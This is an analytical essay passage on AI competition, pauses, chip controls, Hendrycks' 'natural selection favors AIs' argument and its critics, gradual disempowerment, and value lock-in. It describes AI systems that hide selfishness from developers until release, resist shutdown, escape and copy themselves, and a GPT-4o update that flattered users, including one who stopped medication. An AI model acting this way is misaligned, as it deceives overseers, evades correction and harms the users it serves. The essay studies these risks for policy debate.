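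President Trump was reluctant to add new AI guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). On 29 September he and six technology companies signed an accord on internal controls and outside auditors. The Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026) describes the accord as relying on the companies to police themselves. The accord is voluntary, and no court can enforce it.

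The United States and China also began to talk. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, reported that the White House had announced a new dialogue, which would meet by November. On 10 November Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two countries expected to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and had agreed on a direct channel to warn each other of serious incidents. He also said they would keep competing.

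None of these commitments limits what either country may build, but they could lead to limits later. The United States and the Soviet Union set up their hotline in 1963 and agreed on the first limits on their long-range nuclear missiles nine years later, but many other hopeful talks have failed.

By early November 2026, events had gone much as Mechanize would expect, though a determinist and a believer in steering could both have predicted a few short pauses. A stronger test would be a leading company stopping for a year while others carried on, or an agreement that stopped all of them, but neither had happened. A single year is also too short to tell whether people could refuse AI permanently, and it is still early to judge Kulveit's claim about coordination.

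### Who would have to stop?

A pause by one company does little to delay advanced AI, because the arrival date depends on whichever company gets there first. Suppose three companies would reach some milestone in 24, 27 and 30 months, and that a one-year pause sets a company back exactly one year. If only the first company paused, the second would still reach the milestone in 27 months, so the pause would delay it by three months.

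| Who pauses for a year | Months until somebody reaches the milestone | Delay in months |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 24 | 0 |
| The leader | 27 | 3 |
| The leader and the runner-up | 30 | 6 |
| All three | 36 | 12 |

The last of the three companies to join adds as much delay as the other two combined. This gives each company a good reason to wait for the others, so Anthropic's condition about having a lead is more than an excuse. It also makes an agreement much harder to reach as the number of capable developers grows.

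Few developers can train the most advanced models at present, because training them takes enormous numbers of specialised chips. Nvidia designs most of these chips, the Taiwanese company TSMC makes most of the advanced ones, and the Dutch company ASML is the only commercial supplier of the machines that print the chips' finest details. A few governments could therefore restrict the supply, which was never possible with printing presses or encryption software.

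Members of an AI agreement could press other countries to join by refusing to sell them chips, much as the ozone treaty used trade restrictions. But the United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since 2022, which has given China a strong reason to build up its own chip industry. The more chips China can make, the less pressure a threat to withhold them would put on it.

Checking compliance would be easier than it was for biological weapons but harder than for CFCs. Large data centres use as much electricity as a city, so they are hard to hide. However, an outsider can't tell from power use alone whether the chips are training a new model or answering customers' questions. Inspectors would have to go inside, where companies and armies would have secrets to protect.

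The incentives are also much worse than they were for ozone. DuPont could easily do without CFCs, but advanced AI is practically the whole business of OpenAI and Anthropic. Governments expect it to bring military as well as economic advantages, so they have reason to worry about rivals who might keep working in secret.

Open models, which anyone can download and run, limit how long an agreement among the leading closed companies could delay advanced AI. The agreement could still gain some time, because open models trail the best closed ones. If they are a year behind and keep improving at the same pace, a two-year pause by the closed companies alone would delay the next milestone by only a year. To work for longer, an agreement would have to cover the open developers too, before they published their models. Governments can restrict the chips needed to train a model, but once its files are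 on thousands of computers, they face the problem of controlling software that has already spread, which also defeated the US controls on encryption.

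## Advanced AI: which systems spread, and who could steer afterwards

Advanced AI will probably arrive as many competing systems, and people will copy some of them far more than others. Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, argues in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023) that this competition will favour systems that are bad for people, even if nobody wants to build them.

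He first argues that AI meets the conditions for selection. AI agents (programs that carry out tasks with little supervision) will vary because companies and armies want them for different jobs. New agents will resemble earlier ones because developers reuse code, data and designs. Some will spread faster than others because customers buy agents that work well and competitors copy the ones that sell.

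Competition then pushes people to give these agents more freedom. A company that checks everything its agent does is slower than one that doesn't, so managers stop checking after a few months without mistakes. Later they give the agent vaguer goals, a bank account and the power to hire and fire. Companies that refuse lose business to those that don't.

In the last step, Hendrycks expects selfish agents to do best once they have this freedom. By selfish he means that they spread at other people's expense, whether or not they intend to. Suppose one company orders its agent never to break the law, while another orders its agent only to avoid getting caught. The second agent can do everything the first can, and can also break the law when that is profitable. Hendrycks also expects agents to spread faster if they merely seem useful, are hard to switch off, or gather money and influence.

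A small advantage can be enough for an AI system to spread quickly, because AI generations are short. Suppose users prefer a flattering version of a chatbot to an honest one in 55% of comparisons, and the ratio of flattering to honest use grows by a factor of 55/45 with each weekly update. The flattering version would go from 1% of use to half in 23 weeks.

Hendrycks points out that developers have given up a lot of understanding for better performance. Engineers could read the rules that IBM's chess computer Deep Blue followed in 1997, whereas modern systems teach themselves and acquire skills that their makers didn't plan. But this trend doesn't show that AI is becoming more selfish, and one of his own examples suggests that selection can favour better products. Google's Chrome browser displaced Internet Explorer under all three conditions for selection, largely because Internet Explorer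 was slow and failed on many websites.

### Wolves, dogs and stray cats

In *The Selfish Machine?*, the philosophers Boudry and Friederich agree that AI meets the conditions for selection but deny that this must make it selfish. Dogs meet the same conditions, but breeders chose which dogs had puppies and often killed the aggressive ones, so many breeds became gentle and obedient. Hendrycks shows that some selection will act on AI, but his conclusion that AI will become selfish requires selection that nobody guides.

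To compare the two, Boudry and Friederich use a scheme by another philosopher, Peter Godfrey-Smith, who treats evolution as more or less Darwinian along several dimensions:

| | Wild animals | AI under human control |
|---|---|---|
| Who chooses what gets copied | Nobody | Developers and their customers |
| Source of new variants | Mutation and the mixing of parents' genes | Mostly deliberate design and training |
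| Source of inherited traits | Mostly parents | Any earlier system, including a rival's |
| Size of each change | Usually small | Often large |

They consider the first difference the most important. GPT-5 exists because people at OpenAI decided what to build, test and release, not because GPT-4 made slightly different copies of itself that then competed. Those people had good reason to reject a model that showed signs of wanting power.

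Domestication doesn't make an animal safe. People bred some dogs to fight, and an army could select AI for how well it kills. Breeders can also cause harm they never intended. They bred bulldogs for flat faces, and many bulldogs now struggle to breathe.

In response to the concern that market competition could weaken developers' control over AI, Boudry and Friederich argue that other dangerous technologies became safer under competition. Airlines compete hard, yet flying has become much safer because passengers avoid airlines that crash and regulators punish carelessness. Pan Am's poor security before the Lockerbie bombing of 1988 led to expensive settlements that contributed to its bankruptcy.

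The comparison with aircraft is reassuring only where people can see the harm and trace it to its source. Unlike a plane crash, subtly bad advice from a chatbot may go unnoticed. Boudry and Friederich concede that AI is harder to regulate than aircraft, because it has many more uses and its makers understand it less well.

An AI that understood how its developers choose between models could hide its selfishness until after its release. Boudry and Friederich reply that this assumes the AI is already selfish, when Hendrycks set out to explain how selfishness would evolve. They have a point, but an AI could acquire dangerous aims in some other way. Even an AI that nobody had selected for selfishness might seek money and try to avoid being switched off, because both would help it reach many other goals. Boudry and Friederich leave that argument aside.

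### What would make AI go feral?

A domestic animal goes feral when it escapes and people no longer control its breeding. Boudry and Friederich think AI could do the same if it began to copy itself without permission and its copies varied and competed for computing power and money. They agree with Hendrycks that selection would then favour AI that resists being switched off. Some of OpenAI's agents reached the live internet in September 2026, but to go feral, an escaped agent also has to find computers to run on and keep copying itself faster than people delete the copies.

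People may have only partial control over which AI systems spread. For example, anyone can change an open model and share the new version. People still choose which versions to copy, but no single developer can withdraw a bad one. Developers could also lose control gradually if they let AI design its successors and stopped checking the designs.

Mohseni (2026), in *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry*, works out when domestication would last. In his model, an AI is aligned if it cares how people fare, and AI variants that keep more resources for themselves spread faster. Aligned AI then persists only while misaligned variants are reliably penalized, for example because developers retire them or customers leave.

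The faster a misaligned variant would multiply relative to its rivals, the more of its copies people have to remove to keep it from gaining share. If it would multiply 10% more than its rivals each month, they have to remove about 9% of its copies every month. If it would multiply 50% more, they have to remove a third.

Biologists have found such sanctions in nature. Soybean plants feed root bacteria that supply them with nitrogen. In 2003 Toby Kiers and her colleagues stopped some of the bacteria from supplying it by replacing the nitrogen in the air around them with argon. The plants cut the oxygen supply to those bacteria, which then reproduced about half as much. Mohseni points out that such sanctions work only if one partner can withhold something the other needs.

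In 2025, the biologists Paul Rainey and Michael Hochberg raised the possibility in *PNAS* that humans and AI might come to depend on each other so closely that selection acts on the combination, as it now does on cells and the once independent bacteria inside them. It would then be harder to say which had domesticated the other.

### The chatbot that flattered its users

In 2025, OpenAI provided a small example of selection by users. On 25 April it finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. Users soon posted conversations in which the model praised absurd business plans and congratulated someone for stopping their medication. On 28 April, OpenAI began to withdraw the update.

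OpenAI explained in May that it had trained the update partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. People often like to hear that they are right, so these ratings could reward flattery. Together with other changes, the ratings weakened the part of the training that had kept flattery in check. A small group of users then tried the update and seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour was slightly off, but the company had no specific test for flattery and released the update anyway.

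Users' approval thus favoured flattery twice, first during training and then when OpenAI decided whether to release the result. Hendrycks predicted that AI would spread by appearing useful, and the update nearly spread that way. But OpenAI never lost control of it, so the case is closer to breeding bulldogs than to animals going feral. OpenAI could correct the mistake quickly because it ran every copy itself and the flattery was so crude that users made fun of it.

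Subtler problems may be harder to correct. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) examines 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude for signs that the chatbot might be distorting people's beliefs or leading them to act against their own values. Severe cases made up fewer than one in a thousand conversations. But users tended to rate the riskier conversations more highly, so a developer who relied on ratings alone would select for the problem.

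Users can also resist a correction. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT, and many users complained that they had lost a friend or a collaborator. Within about a day, OpenAI promised to restore it for paying customers. These users were defending the ordinary GPT-4o rather than the withdrawn update, and some simply preferred it for their work. Still, their attachment made the model harder to retire, though the model did nothing to preserve itself. OpenAI did retire it from ChatGPT in February 2026, when, by its own count, only 0.1% of users still chose it each day.

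### When institutions no longer need people

Withdrawing a bad model is much easier than changing an economy that has come to depend on AI. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that economies, states and cultures have served people partly because they needed people to function. If AI removes that need, they could stop serving people even if every AI does what its owner asks.

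In the United States, pay for labour has made up about 60% of national output for over a century, and consumer spending makes up about 70%. Companies grow and sell coffee because people have money to buy it, and most people get that money by working. If AI did nearly all the work, the money would go to whoever controlled the AI. Companies might eventually earn more by supplying each other's AI systems than by supplying people, and could then outbid people for land and energy.

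Governments need people as taxpayers, officials and soldiers, which has given them a reason to educate people and sometimes to let them vote. Soldiers can also refuse to fire on a crowd, which limits what a ruler can do. A government that taxed AI companies and used automated police would have less to fear from its citizens.

Culture depends on people in a similar way. An ideology that destroyed its followers used to disappear with them, which limited how harmful a lasting ideology could be. AI can now write and pass on ideas too. In early 2023, Microsoft's Bing chatbot sometimes adopted a moody, hostile personality called Sydney. News stories and posts about Sydney entered the training data of later models, and a few lines of text can now make models from other companies behave the same way. Sydney did little harm, but it shows how behaviour can spread from one AI to another through what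 people publish.

Kulveit and colleagues expect that attempts to fix one of these systems will put more strain on another. If a government replaced lost wages with a monthly payment, for example, people would come to depend on the government for income just as it stopped depending on their taxes.

Their main historical evidence, like Drago's, comes from countries whose governments depend on oil money. *Position* (2026), which proposes a tax on AI use, takes the comparison too far by claiming that most people in Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty. That is wrong for Saudi Arabia and Oman, where governments have spent much of the oil money on public jobs and subsidies for citizens. Oil states are therefore better evidence that people could lose political influence than that they would fall into poverty. Norway has stayed democratic while earning oil money, but it was already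 a democracy when it found the oil.

### Would people let it happen?

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, thinks this story leaves out politics. In his view, Kulveit and colleagues describe only feedback that makes the problem worse, in a society that slides towards catastrophe without serious opposition. He thinks people who lost their jobs would organise, and that their resistance could slow or reverse the process.

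Kulveit and colleagues do discuss resistance, but they expect companies to use their growing wealth to influence laws and public opinion. Who is right may depend on the order of events. A general strike is powerful while people do the work, and much less so after AI has replaced them, so workers might have to resist before most of them have lost anything.

Tom Davidson, a researcher at Forethought, a group that studies the transition to advanced AI, raises a different objection in *thoughts on gradual disempowerment*. He thinks people could own the companies that use AI and have AI invest their money, so an economy without human workers could make them rich. He accepts that culture could become more dangerous once people no longer have to stay productive, but he finds disempowerment convincing mainly if AI has aims of its own or a few people seize power.

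This answer works best for people who already own something. It also relies more on property rights, which governments enforce. A worker who loses her savings can still earn a living, but someone who lives entirely off investments can't.

Some defenders of the argument compare future voters to British monarchs, in whose name officials still collect taxes that no monarch controls. But British monarchs lost their power through open conflict, not through a gradual change that they failed to notice. Parliament fought a civil war against Charles I and executed him in 1649, and his son James II lost the throne in 1688. People who still had power over AI might also fight to keep it.

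*How to Count AIs* (2026) says that people will still vote, regulate AI and redistribute its profits. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) adds that people could keep control of what they care about without controlling AI directly, just as airline passengers can reach their destination without flying the plane. But passengers can switch airlines, and voters need a similar way to make governments and AI companies respond to them.

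### How much could people bargain for?

Mohseni's model shows how quickly people's bargaining position could get worse. Let x be the share of all resources that people receive and s how productive those resources are in their hands. He measures human welfare as

welfare = 1 − e^(−s·x)

Before AI, people hold all the resources (s = 1), and their welfare is 0.63. If AI makes resources ten times as productive, people need only a tenth of them to live as well as before.

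An AI that doesn't care about people will give them resources only in return for what they contribute. If it could produce half as much without them, it would gain from any deal that left it with more than half of the resources, so it could give people their tenth and still be much better off. If it could produce 95% as much without them, it would offer at most 5%, and their welfare would fall to 0.39. If it didn't need them at all, they would get their tenth only if they could credibly threaten to destroy more than a tenth of what it could produce.

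The model treats AI as a single party with goals of its own, which may be wrong. If AI remains a tool, Mohseni says, the other party is the people who control it. The same numbers then apply to ordinary people bargaining with a few owners who no longer need their labour. Mohseni assumes, without proving it, that AI will need people less as it improves, but new kinds of work could keep people useful for a long time.

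### Could deliberate steering become permanent?

All this assumes that competition continues and that nobody can control its overall direction. In *On the emergence of history's reins* (2024), Owen Cotton-Barratt and Raymond Douglas consider how that could change. They argue that evolution, and later the spread of ideas, shaped the world without foresight, and that even today people mostly plan on a small or medium scale. People planned the eradication of smallpox, but nobody planned factory farming as a whole, which grew out of many people's wish for cheap meat.

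Deliberate steering would become the dominant force if a powerful enough person or group could foresee new forces, such as a technology or an ideology, well enough to shape them, cared about the distant future, and could act in a coordinated way. Cotton-Barratt and Douglas call this change the Choice Transition and think it very likely to happen eventually. Whoever was steering could then prevent the rise of any force that threatened their control, so the change might never be reversed.

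AI could make it easier to steer which systems spread. It could improve forecasts and let governments negotiate far more agreements than human diplomats have time for. It could also concentrate power by letting a small group run a large country without deputies who might disobey. But competition among AI companies could make the world harder to predict, and could force out anyone who spent money on goals other than growth, so it is uncertain whether foresight would improve faster than the world grew more complicated.

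A democracy, or many groups with different values, could bring about the Choice Transition without a dictator if they were good enough at avoiding outcomes that none of them wanted.

In *AGI and Lock-in* (2022), Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman explain how an institution's founders might have a lasting influence through artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do essentially any mental work a person can. Human institutions change partly because their founders die and their successors reinterpret the rules. An institution run by AGI could store an exact copy of an AI with the founders' values and consult it whenever a dispute arose.

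Digital copies can also correct each other's errors. If each copy has a 1% chance of becoming corrupted in any year, and the institution restores damaged copies to match the majority every year, then a majority of five copies would be corrupted in the same year about once in 100,000 years. With nine copies, this would happen about once in 80 million years. Real copies wouldn't fail independently, though, since one war or computer virus could affect them all. Finnveden and colleagues argue that such an institution could last for millions of years if the world's main economic and military powers agreed to set it up and gave it the means to defend itself.

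A guardian would then actively stop anyone from switching, even if nearly everyone wanted to, which doesn't happen with keyboards and internet addresses. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) similarly counts human disempowerment as permanent only if people have lost their influence and have no realistic way to regain it.

Finnveden and colleagues mainly discuss what would be possible. MacAskill argues in *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025) that there is a serious chance that events this century will more or less permanently affect how good the future is, even if humanity survives regardless. He uses "path dependence" more broadly than economists do, for any lasting outcome that could have been different. Besides institutions run by AGI, he considers the possibility that rulers could live indefinitely, that parents or governments could design the next generation's values, and that a single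 group could take control of the world.

Permanent values would be dangerous even if the people who chose them meant well. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) describes a hypothetical AI trained in the 1960s on moral views that many people then considered acceptable. An institution that preserved those views perfectly would have prevented people from correcting them.

### Avoiding both kinds of lock-in

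Unrestrained competition could lock in a world that nobody chose, in which institutions no longer need people. But anyone powerful enough to end the competition could lock in their own values instead. In *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz writes that "All known options seem horrible". That may be too pessimistic, but each of the main proposals has a serious weakness.

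Cotton-Barratt and Douglas hope that a broad coalition could start steering before any single group can seize control. AI could make this easier by inspecting secret laboratories and reporting only whether they had broken an agreement. But each side would have to trust the inspector, and would worry about who had built it. Tools that help many governments work together could also help a small group plot. Cotton-Barratt and Douglas think such a coalition probably isn't feasible yet.

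Hendrycks considers having a group of cooperative AI systems keep selfish ones in check. He calls this group an AI Leviathan, after Thomas Hobbes's name for an all-powerful state. The group could work against feral AI if it had far more resources. But it would then be strong enough to overrule people too, so its makers would have to get its values right, or at least leave people a way to change them.

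Kulveit and colleagues would prefer to keep people influential in the first place. They propose measuring how much of the economy AI controls, limiting its influence and strengthening democratic control. These measures wouldn't require a world ruler, but the limits, like a pause in development, would probably have to be international to work. Kulveit and colleagues admit that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan.

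*Position* suggests taxing AI early, while governments still have to listen to their citizens. An early tax could at least create agencies, and recipients who would fight to keep the tax. But the proposal relies on governments to continue sharing the money after they no longer need their citizens' support, and a later government could repeal the tax or keep the revenue.

An international authority might also have narrow powers. The ozone treaty restricts particular chemicals without running its members' economies, and an AI treaty could ban systems that copy themselves without permission while leaving most other competition alone. But AI changes much faster than refrigerants do, so the authority would need new powers to keep up, and each new power would make it more dangerous if the wrong people took it over.

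Governments could put an expiry date on those powers. The United States Constitution barred Congress from banning slave imports before 1808. That clause protected a terrible practice for twenty years, but because it expired, Congress could ban the imports from January 1, 1808 without amending the Constitution. An expiry date on an AI authority would similarly let later generations reconsider. It would work only if somebody could still force the authority to give up its powers when the date came.
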